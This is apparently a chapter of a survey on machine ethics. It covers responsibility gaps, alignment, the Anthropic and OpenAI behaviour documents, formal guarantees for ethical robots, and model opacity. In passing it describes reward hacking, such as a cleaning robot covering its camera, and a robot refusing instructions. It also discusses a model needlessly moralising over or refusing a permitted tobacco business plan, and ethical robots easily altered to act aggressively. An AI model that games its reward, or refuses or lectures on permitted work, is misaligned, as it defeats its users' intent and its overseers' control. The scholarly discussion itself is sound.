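In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias attacked the premise that machines do only what people made them do. He argued that the manufacturer or operator is normally responsible for a machine because they control it, and that control requires being able to predict what it will do. They lose this control when machines learn, for example with neural networks. If the manufacturer can't predict the machine's behaviour even in principle, it isn't fair to hold the manufacturer responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Society would have to stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't bridge.

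The Andersons' wish to blame the designers conflicts with this argument, because blaming them may be unfair when the machine is a learned one. Robert Sparrow took up the problem for autonomous weapons in 2007, and much of the later debate has been about killing in war. The replies differ in how much they concede to Matthias.

One reply is that a maker can foresee how often something will go wrong without foreseeing when. Suppose the maker of the reminder robot tests it on 20,000 refusals, and it calls the nurse too late in 4 of them. If residents then refuse 100,000 doses a year, the maker should expect about 20 late calls. It can't predict which residents will suffer, but it sold the robot knowing the approximate number, and it can answer for that decision. This fits Müller's suspicion, mentioned earlier, that the real issue is how to distribute the risk. The reply is weaker for faults that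 the tests never touched. If every test patient took a single medicine, the rate of 4 in 20,000 doesn't cover residents who take two. The maker may still be at fault for testing too narrowly, but not once the tests are as broad as anyone could reasonably ask.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denied that the gap exists. He argued that responsibility takes several forms, and that it can be appropriate to demand an explanation from someone or expect them to put things right even when it isn't appropriate to blame them. A company that wasn't careless can still owe a resident's family an explanation of what happened and be obliged to change the robot. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also distinguished several forms of responsibility, but they found four gaps: in blame, in people's ability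 to explain their actions to one another, in officials' ability to account to the public, and in engineers' awareness of their duty to prevent harm. They wanted designers and institutions to close these gaps by keeping systems under meaningful human control.

John Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Some choices are tragic because every option does a serious wrong, and making them leaves people feeling guilty and deceiving themselves about what they did. Danaher argued that handing some of these choices to machines, and accepting the resulting responsibility gap, could sometimes be a worthwhile relief. The danger is that organisations would start to describe ordinary negligence as tragedy.

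Either outcome of this debate counts against the idea that the difference is only one of emphasis. If responsibility gaps exist, some machines break norms when no person does, so the norms can't all be norms for people. If Tigard is right and people can always answer in some way, they still need a standard for the machine's behaviour to know which of its acts to answer for.

### Classifications that cut across the line

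Other authors have divided the subject without contrasting machines' conduct with people's. Ratti, for instance, distinguishes between judging a system's goals ("ethics and AI"), redesigning the system ("ethics in AI"), and studying how it interacts with the practices around it ("ethics of AI"). The last includes studying how recommendation software cuts people off from other viewpoints because they see little news anywhere else.

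Ratti's classification has no separate category for machine ethics. Teaching the reminder robot to handle refusals better would count as ethics in AI, but so would an engineer's decision to collect less data about residents, which has little to do with the robot's conduct. Ratti is interested in the kind of expertise a job takes, and for that purpose it makes little difference whether the result concerns the robot's conduct or the engineer's.

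He shows that one ethical theory can be used for all three jobs. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach is a way to judge policies by what people are actually free to do and be. The United Nations used it in a 2019 roadmap to ask whether AI fits the development goals of poorer countries. Alex London and Hoda Heidari formalized it in 2024 so that designers could build AI systems as assistive technologies. It also explains why the same technology helps some people and not others. A bicycle widens a person's options much more in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in the Amazon forest.

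Ratti also thinks that confusing the kinds leads to unfair criticism. Luke Munn had called the published AI principles meaningless because they are too abstract to apply. Ratti replies that people are supposed to weigh principles against each other, as they do with the provisions of a constitution, and then write specific standards themselves. Someone who expects "be fair" to work like a line of code is judging a document in ethics and AI as if it were ethics in AI. This is a reasonable defence of principles, but it protects a company only if the company then writes the standards.

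Samuel Segun objected to the vocabulary instead. In *From Machine Ethics to Computational Ethics* (2021), he complained that authors conflate robot ethics and machine ethics, the two usual divisions of the field, and that "machine ethics" is too broad a name for embedding ethics in AI systems. He proposed calling that work "computational ethics" and treated all three as distinct. His proposal has a point, since asking how to express a duty in a form that a computer can process is different from asking whether a machine could be a moral agent. Someone could make progress on the first question while answering no to the second.

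Many authors use the terms less carefully. Some, like Lu, use "AI ethics" almost as a synonym for machine ethics. Poulsen and colleagues use it both for the whole field and for the larger of its two branches, so machine ethics is sometimes part of AI ethics and sometimes the other branch. This usage is weak evidence that the difference is one of emphasis, because authors who merge the terms rarely argue that the questions are the same. Usually they just have one of the questions in mind.

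### Machine ethics and alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the intentions or values people want them to have. It tests the distinction well because it aims to shape the machine's behaviour, as machine ethics does, but companies do it as part of building and selling their products. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) compared machine ethics with alignment because researchers had begun to use the names interchangeably.

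They trace alignment to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Decades before the 2005 symposium on machine ethics, he warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Much alignment research deals with failures that have little to do with ethics. In "reward hacking", a system finds a way to score well on the measure used in training without doing what people wanted. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera. The same problem could arise with any goal, good or bad. Vishwanath and Slavkovik call alignment's connection with ethics rather weak.

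Vishwanath and Slavkovik's clearest contrast is about where the ethical standard comes from. Machine ethicists usually start from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, duties or the virtues, and try to build an agent that acts on it. Alignment researchers tend to start from what people value and agree on, and draw on political philosophy and the social sciences. The first approach is difficult because philosophers don't agree on a moral theory, and existing machines capture only part of the one they are supposed to follow. The second is difficult because human values change, and someone has to decide whose values count and when to retrain the model. Vishwanath and Slavkovik conclude that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour.

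Their contrast is a little too sharp. The Andersons' robot got its principle from cases on which people had already judged what was right, and the Andersons wanted humans to keep the decision where the ethics is disputed, so their approach already appealed to consensus. Conversely, the makers of Delphi, a model trained to predict the moral judgements of American participants, said they relied on John Rawls's philosophy, though critics complained that they had left out what Rawls meant by justice. People evidently do both kinds of work in the same projects, though not always well.

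*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, is the most influential account of the decisions that alignment requires. Gabriel argues that the task is to select principles that are fair to people who disagree, because reasonable people hold different views about value and will continue to. In the passage that Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote, he rejects the idea that the task is to find the correct moral theory and put it into machines. He takes several methods for selecting fair principles from political theory.

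The methods can give different answers. Suppose a company has to decide whether its robot should tell a daughter that her mother keeps refusing her pills. Some families think a daughter has a right to know, and others think it is none of her business. One method is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. Both groups probably agree that the robot should call a nurse when the mother's life is in danger, but that doesn't settle what it should do otherwise. Another method is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, under which people choose without knowing who they will be. Someone who might be either the mother or the daughter would perhaps let each mother decide for herself. A third method is a vote. If 60% of the families want daughters to know, the robot tells every daughter, including those whose mothers voted against it.

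Vishwanath and Slavkovik offer fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers as an example of reaching an overlapping consensus. This seems wrong, because if 60 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, the training pushes the model towards the majority's answer, regardless of what the other 40 could have accepted. The process is closer to a vote among people the company selected.

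Gabriel's point shows how closely the two fields depend on each other, but it doesn't merge them. The robot could perfectly follow its rule about telling daughters even if the company had chosen that rule unfairly, so whether the robot meets its standard is a separate question from whether the company set that standard fairly.

### What two companies ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Both companies say their models don't always behave that way.

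Anthropic says it wrote *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) with Claude as its main reader. The document asks Claude to avoid even white lies and not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. Several Claude models contributed to the text. In these respects, it is an ambitious work of machine ethics.

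But the document also contains promises that only Anthropic can keep. The company promises to be open, for example in the reports it publishes on its models, about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. Askell and colleagues also promise Claude that Anthropic will explain its reasoning instead of just dictating, try to develop ways for Claude to register disagreement, and, except in extreme cases, keep the parameters of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists. These promises to Claude are norms for how people should treat a machine, the category that Asaro added to the usual two.

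OpenAI, by contrast, says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it writes the Model Spec mainly for humans, so that employees, users and policymakers can understand and debate how the model should behave. Yet apart from an overview, most of the *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model. The international lawyer Yuval Shany criticises Anthropic's choice of audience in an article excerpted on the University of Oxford page *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He argues that if Anthropic thinks its text is inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suits them. So neither company's choice of audience reliably shows whose conduct its document is about.

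OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and it reorganises the Spec around five values. In the summary by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, these are to be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. He notes that the company's "red-line principles", its commitments about how it will deploy its models, are unchanged from earlier versions. On several subjects the company now has one norm for the model and another for itself:

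| Subject | Asked of the model | Undertaken by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Follow instructions according to their rank | Benefit humanity |
| Severe harm | Refuse to help with it, whoever gives the instruction | Never let its models facilitate it, in any deployment |
| Human control | Support people's efforts to oversee, correct or shut down the model | Not allow uses that undermine human autonomy or civic participation |
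| Privacy | Use what it knows about a user in proportion to the task | Safeguard people's privacy when they use AI |
| Objectivity | Don't slant an answer to suit what the user seems to want to hear | Never use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity |

"Undertaken" may be too strong a word, since OpenAI wrote these commitments and can rewrite them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October version was a fifth. That version lets users override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which they previously could not do. OpenAI changed what counts as good conduct for the model by moving a heading, and people who think the change was a mistake have a complaint against OpenAI.

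The row about purpose is the most revealing. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the "chain of command", which ranks the Spec's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then those of developers who build on the model, then those of users. OpenAI's reason is close to Gabriel's. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and it violates the Spec if it opens by saying that such a business needs ethical justification.

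The model's standard differs from the company's, even though a critic who reduces machine ethics to AI ethics can rightly say that OpenAI has given itself both duties, to benefit humanity and to build models that follow the ranking. An OpenAI employee who refused to work on a product for tobacco companies might be acting well by the company's stated purpose, while a model that refused to write the plan would be doing badly by the Spec. Leaving the moral question to the user is also a moral position, and fairness to people who disagree does not obviously support it when the product kills people who never took part in the conversation.

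OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much ethics to ask of a model. thezvi describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as a description of character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast, because OpenAI dropped instructions to love humanity and be curious as part of what it called removing style guidance. He objects that loving humanity isn't a style. Researchers at the 2005 symposium had a similar disagreement, with some wanting to build in duties and others wanting a machine to develop something more like judgement. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI is looking for new training methods so that its models learn the values as well as the specific principles.

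The commitment on objectivity shows why a company can't put all its norms into the model. Objectivity is a default that ranks at the level of users, so a user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer. Instructions from OpenAI, which it can send to the model without the user seeing them, rank higher. The ranking doesn't stop OpenAI from telling ChatGPT to favour a political party or a sponsor, so the company has to promise separately that it won't. If it broke the promise, a model that followed the chain of command exactly would give millions of people slanted answers.

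## How did rule-based machine ethics try to guarantee ethical behaviour?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models sometimes fail to follow the companies' documents. Researchers who built ethical machines from explicit rules wanted something firmer, a *guarantee*, which is a proof that a machine meets a *specification* (an exact statement of what it must and must not do) in every case that the stated assumptions cover. From the mid-2000s onwards, they produced several such proofs for machines far simpler than a language model.

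### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished three ways to build an ethical machine. In *top-down* design, the builders start from an ethical theory or a list of rules and write a program that applies it. In *bottom-up* design, the machine starts without a theory and learns from examples or from rewards for good behaviour. *Hybrid* design combines the two. Winfield and colleagues later used the first two terms the other way round, calling training "top-down" and predefined rules "bottom-up".

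*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a purely top-down program. It applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one likely to produce the most pleasure overall. The user estimates how pleasant each action will be for each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

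Suppose an old woman has refused a pill, and the choice is whether to remind her again. Another reminder is very likely to annoy her a little (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and somewhat likely to please her daughter a great deal (2 × 0.5 = 1.0), so it scores 0.2. Leaving her alone is somewhat likely to please her a little (0.5) and to displease her daughter a little (−0.5), so it scores 0. Jeremy therefore recommends the reminder, based on a calculation that leaves out the woman's right to refuse.

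Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person can, because it calculates strictly and impartially. But they rejected the theory, as most ethicists do, because it can require violating one person's rights to benefit others. A machine guaranteed to follow a flawed theory can therefore still act unethically.

### MedEthEx: learning how to weigh duties

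MedEthEx, a hybrid system built by Anderson and colleagues, took its duties from philosophers and learned from cases how to weigh them. W. D. Ross had argued in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, which they should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, beyond consulting one's intuition, and Anderson and colleagues wanted a machine to fill this gap.

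MedEthEx advises health workers only on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It uses the same three duties as the Andersons' reminder robot: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 if it seriously violates the duty to +2 if it satisfies the duty as much as possible.

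In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. He refuses because of a long-held religious belief that forbids medication, so Anderson and colleagues count his decision as fully autonomous.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

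According to the ethicists, the correct answer is to accept. Anderson and colleagues gave the program this case and three others. One patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety (accept). Another refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer (try again). The last refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed (try again). They also gave the program each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong answer.

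It then used *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Write N, B and A for one action's scores on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus the other action's scores. The program learned that an action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

- A ≥ 3
- N ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- N ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
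- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting has A = 3, so the top line is true and the program recommends it. Trying again has N = 4, B = 4 and A = −3. No line allows an A below −2, so the program does not recommend it, even though a life is at stake. In English, the principle is to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose the patient a great benefit, which is close to the reminder robot's principle. Anderson and colleagues regarded this as a small discovery in ethics. An advantage of the method is that a person can read the result.

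The dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous. The program learned from 4 cases and gave the right answer in the other 14. This is less impressive as a test of learning than it sounds, because the refusal is fully autonomous in half of the 18 cases, and the answer there is always to accept it. The standard for a right answer came from a book by two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist. With so few cases, anyone can write out all 18 answers and check them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the learning.

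### Proofs in deontic logic

Most machines face too many situations for anyone to list. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can first prove the action permissible. They distrusted testing because a program can pass every trial and still fail the next time.

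The proofs use a *deontic logic*, which adds obligation to ordinary logic. The standard version has a symbol O, so that OP means "it ought to be the case that P". An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, and permitted if it isn't forbidden. Two of the axioms are:

- O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ). If P ought to bring Q with it, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case too.
- OP → ¬O¬P. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

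This logic can express that a patient ought to get pain relief, but not who ought to provide it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a richer logic, developed by the philosopher John Horty, that can also express that a particular robot ought to bring something about and that it does so.

People choose an ethical code and translate it into formulas. They add general truths, for example about the order of events, and facts about the place, such as the hospital's floor plan. Theorem-proving software then works out what follows. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs that robots take only permissible actions, and that they perform every relevant obligatory action, except where obligations tie or conflict. If the software can't settle a question, the robot stops and waits for people to settle it.

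Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The robots could switch off the life support to obtain the organs, or delay the drug to save money. There are four candidate codes, and people have ranked the possible outcomes, with the best being the one in which neither robot does anything of the kind. The proof for the most humane code is short:

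1. Under this code, the first robot ought to see to it that life support continues, and the second that the drug is not delayed.
2. Each robot does what it ought to do.
3. So life support continues and the patient gets the drug on time.
4. This is the outcome that people ranked best.

The software could not derive the best outcome from any of the other three codes. Step 2, however, is an assumption. Bringsjord and colleagues call it natural, and it is for a robot that consults the prover before every act, but someone still has to build a robot that always does so.

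Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged a harder problem, which is that people misbehave too. In a puzzle published by Roderick Chisholm in 1963 and retold here for a hospital, Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation. It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones doesn't operate. This situation is ordinary, but standard deontic logic implies that Jones both ought and ought not to tell the patient, which contradicts the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot relying on this system could "prove" that any act was permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt other deontic logics that avoid the problem.

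They were less worried about speed, because they thought that a code and the relevant facts would come to at most four million formulas, which theorem provers could already handle. But reasoning in more expressive logics is slower, and for some of them no procedure can settle every question. They noted that even Asimov's three laws need a more expressive logic than their hospital example.

### Model checking an agent's choices

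A deontic proof derives what follows from an ethical code, while *model checking* examines the program that will actually run. A model checker explores every state that the program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in each. If an aircraft's choice depended only on whether its brakes had failed, whether another aircraft was ahead and whether someone was standing to the right, the checker would go through all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. A human tester might try only five and miss a situation in which the property fails.

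Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, applied this to an unmanned aircraft whose high-level decisions are made by a *rational agent*, a program with beliefs, goals and a library of plans. They assumed that the agent's ordinary plans were ethical and that formal verification had already shown them to obey the rules pilots must follow. The agent considers ethics only when no ordinary plan applies or the current one isn't working. It then requests new plans from separate planning software, each with a note of the ethical concerns it might violate, and picks the best according to a ranking that people have supplied.

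In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has wandered onto the ground to the right. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | Risks, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
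| Straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares plans by their gravest risk and breaks ties by the number of violations. On that basis it turns left. Every plan involves at least one of the four violations, so prohibiting all four would leave the agent no permitted option.

In the fuller version of this work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) were able to formally verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The agent may still do something bad, but only when it believes it has no better option.

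### The ethical governor

Another way to constrain a complicated machine is to check each action before the machine takes it, rather than prove the whole machine correct. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed doing this for armed robots with an *ethical governor*. The robot's other software generates an action, and the governor checks it against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. The governor permits a lethal action only if it breaks no prohibition and the orders require it.

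A governor runs while the machine is working, whereas a model checker is used beforehand. Engineers don't need to understand how the rest of the software arrived at its suggestions, as long as every suggestion passes through the governor. But a veto helps only when doing nothing is safe. If a governor vetoed all three routes for the aircraft with failed brakes, the aircraft would keep rolling towards the one in front. Dennis and colleagues therefore had their agent rank its plans rather than just forbid the bad ones.

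Arkin never tested his original governor on real robots, according to Winfield and colleagues. In 2017, however, he and two co-authors gave a governor to a robot that observed conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot could sense how loudly the patient was speaking, whether the patient stood up to leave, and whether the adviser asked the patient to take a medicine. It interrupted if, for instance, the records showed that the patient had reacted badly to that medicine before.

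The two methods can also work together. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking on a governor like the one in Winfield's laboratory robot. The governor simulates the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. Proving properties of this small component is easier than proving them for the whole robot.

### What each guarantee assumes

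All these results establish that the machine meets the specification if the assumptions are true, but people still have to find out whether they are.

| Method | What it establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | The principle gives the ethicists' answer in all 18 cases | The scores that describe the patient, and the ethicists' answers |
| Deontic proof | An act is permitted or obligatory under the chosen code | The code, the facts about the place, and a robot that acts on the proofs |
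| Model checking | The agent picks the best-ranked plan that it believes it has | The ranking, the sensors, and the planner's notes about risks |
| Ethical governor | No act that breaks the constraints gets through | The constraints, the sensors, and a safe way to do nothing |

The specification may be wrong. Under the harshest of the four hospital codes, the same kind of proof shows that one robot will switch off the life support and the other will withhold the drug. The proof is valid, and the only protection is that people wouldn't choose such a code. A smaller mistake appears in the aircraft paper, where the listing of the agent's program reverses the ranks for the brake failure, giving 4 to damaging the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting the manned one. This is probably a slip, since the agent turns left in the text. But an agent that combined those numbers with the rule in the text would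 steer straight at the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the best-ranked plan.

Perception may also be wrong. Suppose the aircraft's cameras miss the person on the right. The agent then believes that turning right risks only damage to the aircraft itself, which ranks as less serious than hitting the runway lights, so it turns right. It has still chosen the most ethical plan given its beliefs. Michael Fisher, one of the researchers, wrote in slides for a 2015 workshop that by verifying the agent, "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do". The researchers also wrote stand-in planning software for each scenario in the aircraft study, so nobody had shown that a real planner would note the right risks.

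MedEthEx has no sensors, but its advice depends just as much on the information people enter. If the health worker decides that the man's religious belief is an irrational fear, his refusal is no longer fully autonomous, and the autonomy score for accepting it falls from +2 to +1. Trying again then has N = 4 and A = −2, which satisfies the third line of the principle, so MedEthEx recommends trying again. The one-point change reverses the advice, and judging whether to make that change is the hardest part of the case.

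The remaining assumption is that the domain is bounded. Each of the three differences in MedEthEx can take nine values, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, of which the refusal dilemma uses very few. Anderson and colleagues admitted that the learned principle is somewhat speculative where there are no examples, because the program treats it as correct until it receives a counterexample. In a different dilemma, one action might be worse than the other on every duty, with N = −1, B = −3 and A = −1. These values satisfy the second line of the principle, so the program ranks the worse action above the better one. It also ranks the better action above the worse one, because the reversed differences satisfy the principle too. This contradiction can't occur in the 18 cases, where the autonomy scores always differ by at least 2. Anderson and colleagues planned to test the principle on other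 dilemmas and refine it, as their method requires, but each new dilemma would need its own check.

### Is a guaranteed machine only an implicit ethical agent?

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, proposed that a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. Demonstrating that the machine complies then means showing what it cannot do. By this standard, they classed both a vehicle with Arkin's governor and the verified aircraft agent, which Slavkovik had helped to create, as merely implicit ethical agents.

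An explicit ethical agent, in their sense, must meet two conditions. Some theory of which actions are ethical must predict its behaviour at least partly, and better than any other known theory. It must also be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and some stairs. If engineers could list everything that might happen in the house and prove that the robot never pushes the child down the stairs, it would be an implicit ethical agent. In an open environment they can't do this, and they can promise only that the robot will always take certain considerations into account.

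Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define an explicit ethical agent in a way that rules out guaranteed good behaviour. That seems a reason to doubt the definition, since a person who could be relied on never to push a toddler downstairs would not be a lesser moral agent for it. In Moor's original distinction, an explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do, and the aircraft agent does this in a simple way. Winfield and colleagues called comparable robots certainly implicit and arguably explicit ethical agents.

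A machine that cannot break a rule cannot break it even when it should, as when a driverless car could avoid a serious accident by crossing a line it normally must not cross. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik accept that assurances are possible for implicit agents, but think that explicit agency is needed where the context is unpredictable or too complex for designers to settle everything in advance. Proofs are also hardest to obtain in these contexts.

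### Disagreement, laboratory robots and misuse

The oldest obstacle is that people disagree about ethics. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because medical ethicists agree more than most, and they acknowledged that their program could learn only as far as the experts agreed. They thought an advisory program could refer disputed cases to its user, but a robot acting alone can't do this. Bringsjord and colleagues let their readers choose the ethical theory and allowed a mixture, such as utilitarianism for doses of painkiller and strict duties for mercy killing. They added that their approach is useless where people can't formulate a code, and they strongly recommended that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations without principles that experts can state in plain language.

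Almost two decades later, the problem was still open. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) asked what properties one should try to prove about an ethical machine when some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argued that asking the people affected what they value, and verifying the machine against their answers, isn't enough to guarantee that the machine is correct. They already had many tools for checking a specification, and asked their colleagues for a more systematic way to write one.

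In 2019 Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experiments with ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. In one, by Bringsjord and others, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to choose whether to answer an attack with violence. In another, a robot refused instructions that it calculated would harm it. Winfield and colleagues considered perception a major obstacle to practical use. A care robot, for example, has to recognise that someone is in danger, and the danger depends on things like how frail the person is and whether a nurse is in the room.

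Even a robot that works as intended can later be altered to behave unethically. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield reported turning an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one in three experiments, and said this was remarkably easy. To protect people, such a robot has to predict which of its actions would harm them, and the same predictions allow it to choose a harmful action. Model checking would not prevent this. Reversing the aircraft agent's four ranks would be enough to corrupt it, and it would still provably choose the best-ranked plan. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineers can't prevent such misuse on their own, and that preventing it will require laws about who may deploy these robots and how.

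## What do opacity and uncurated data each change?

People could read the rules inside the verified machines, and they had chosen the codes and cases behind those rules. Neither is true of most of a large language model. Opacity and uncurated data can occur separately, and they cause different problems.

### Four ways to learn ethics

MedEthEx's principle fits on four lines and came from four cases that an ethicist had judged. Two other systems from the same years each lacked one of these advantages.

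In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), Marcello Guarini used a system whose reasoning couldn't be read. He trained a small neural network on short descriptions of someone killing another person or letting them die, with each act labelled acceptable or unacceptable. He wanted to explore the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people can make moral judgements without principles. The network could classify some cases that weren't in its training data. Guarini had picked the training cases himself, so he knew what each one contained. But the network produced only verdicts, without reasons. If the killer in every acceptable case had happened to be a woman, the network might have learned to rely on that, and its verdicts on similar cases would have looked fine.

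Guarini also argued that principles best explain how people deal with apparent inconsistencies in their judgments. When people notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, they look for a difference that would justify this, and if they can't find one, they change one of the verdicts.

Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed a system whose workings people could read but whose data nobody had selected. Their paper for the 2005 symposium, *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, describes a "safety valve" for a machine that talks with people. The program would search the web for what people write about an act and its consequences, and count the good and bad reactions. They wrote that the machine would be "imitating millions, not a few".

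Suppose such a robot is deciding whether to lock an old woman's front door at night so that she can't wander off. It finds 900 passages about doing this, 600 with approving words and 300 with disapproving ones, so it locks the door. Anyone can see why it did so. They can also open the pages the passages came from, and may find that nearly all the writers are tired relatives on carers' forums, because people who are locked in seldom post.

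| System | Can people read how it decides? | Who chose what it learned from? | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Yes | An ethicist and the researchers | A principle that fails outside its 18 cases |
| Guarini's network | No | Guarini | A right verdict for a wrong reason |
| Rzepka and Araki's word counts | Yes | Nobody | An accurate count of a lopsided opinion |
| A large language model | Only in part | Developers for fine-tuning, nobody for most of the pretraining text | Either of the last two, and it may be hard to tell which |

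The worry with Guarini's network is whether it has learned what its teacher meant, whereas with the word counts, people know exactly what the machine has learned and worry about whether it is any good.

Opacity matters less when a machine has few possible inputs. If someone replaced MedEthEx's four lines with an unreadable network, people would lose the explanation, but they could still check all 18 answers. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can check all of its answers.

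### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a firm hides its program from competitors or from people who would game it. The second is that most people can't read code. The third, which affects experts too, is a mismatch between how a learning program combines thousands of factors at once and how people reason.

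Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A regulator can order a bank to disclose its formula to an auditor, and schools can teach more people to program, but neither would help with the mismatch. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Anyone can read the weights, but a person recognises a swindle by its story of a stranger who has a fortune and needs a bank account to put it in, and the weights don't contain that story. Rzepka and Araki's counts have the same limitation, so "readable" in the table means only that people can follow the calculation, not that they can find a moral reason in it.

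Secrecy and the mismatch often occur together in language models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. But Alibaba publishes the parameters of many of its Qwen models, so outsiders can study what remains opaque even when the parameters are public.

### How much of a model can people read?

The natural place to start interpreting a network is its *neurons*. Each neuron combines many inputs into a single number, and researchers say it "fires" when that number is far from zero. For years, the usual view was that neurons often mix unrelated concepts because a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split the network's activity into a much longer list of cleaner "features", and studied those instead.

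In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish it. He now thinks the best-known example of a muddled neuron, which fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, simply detects V-shapes. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

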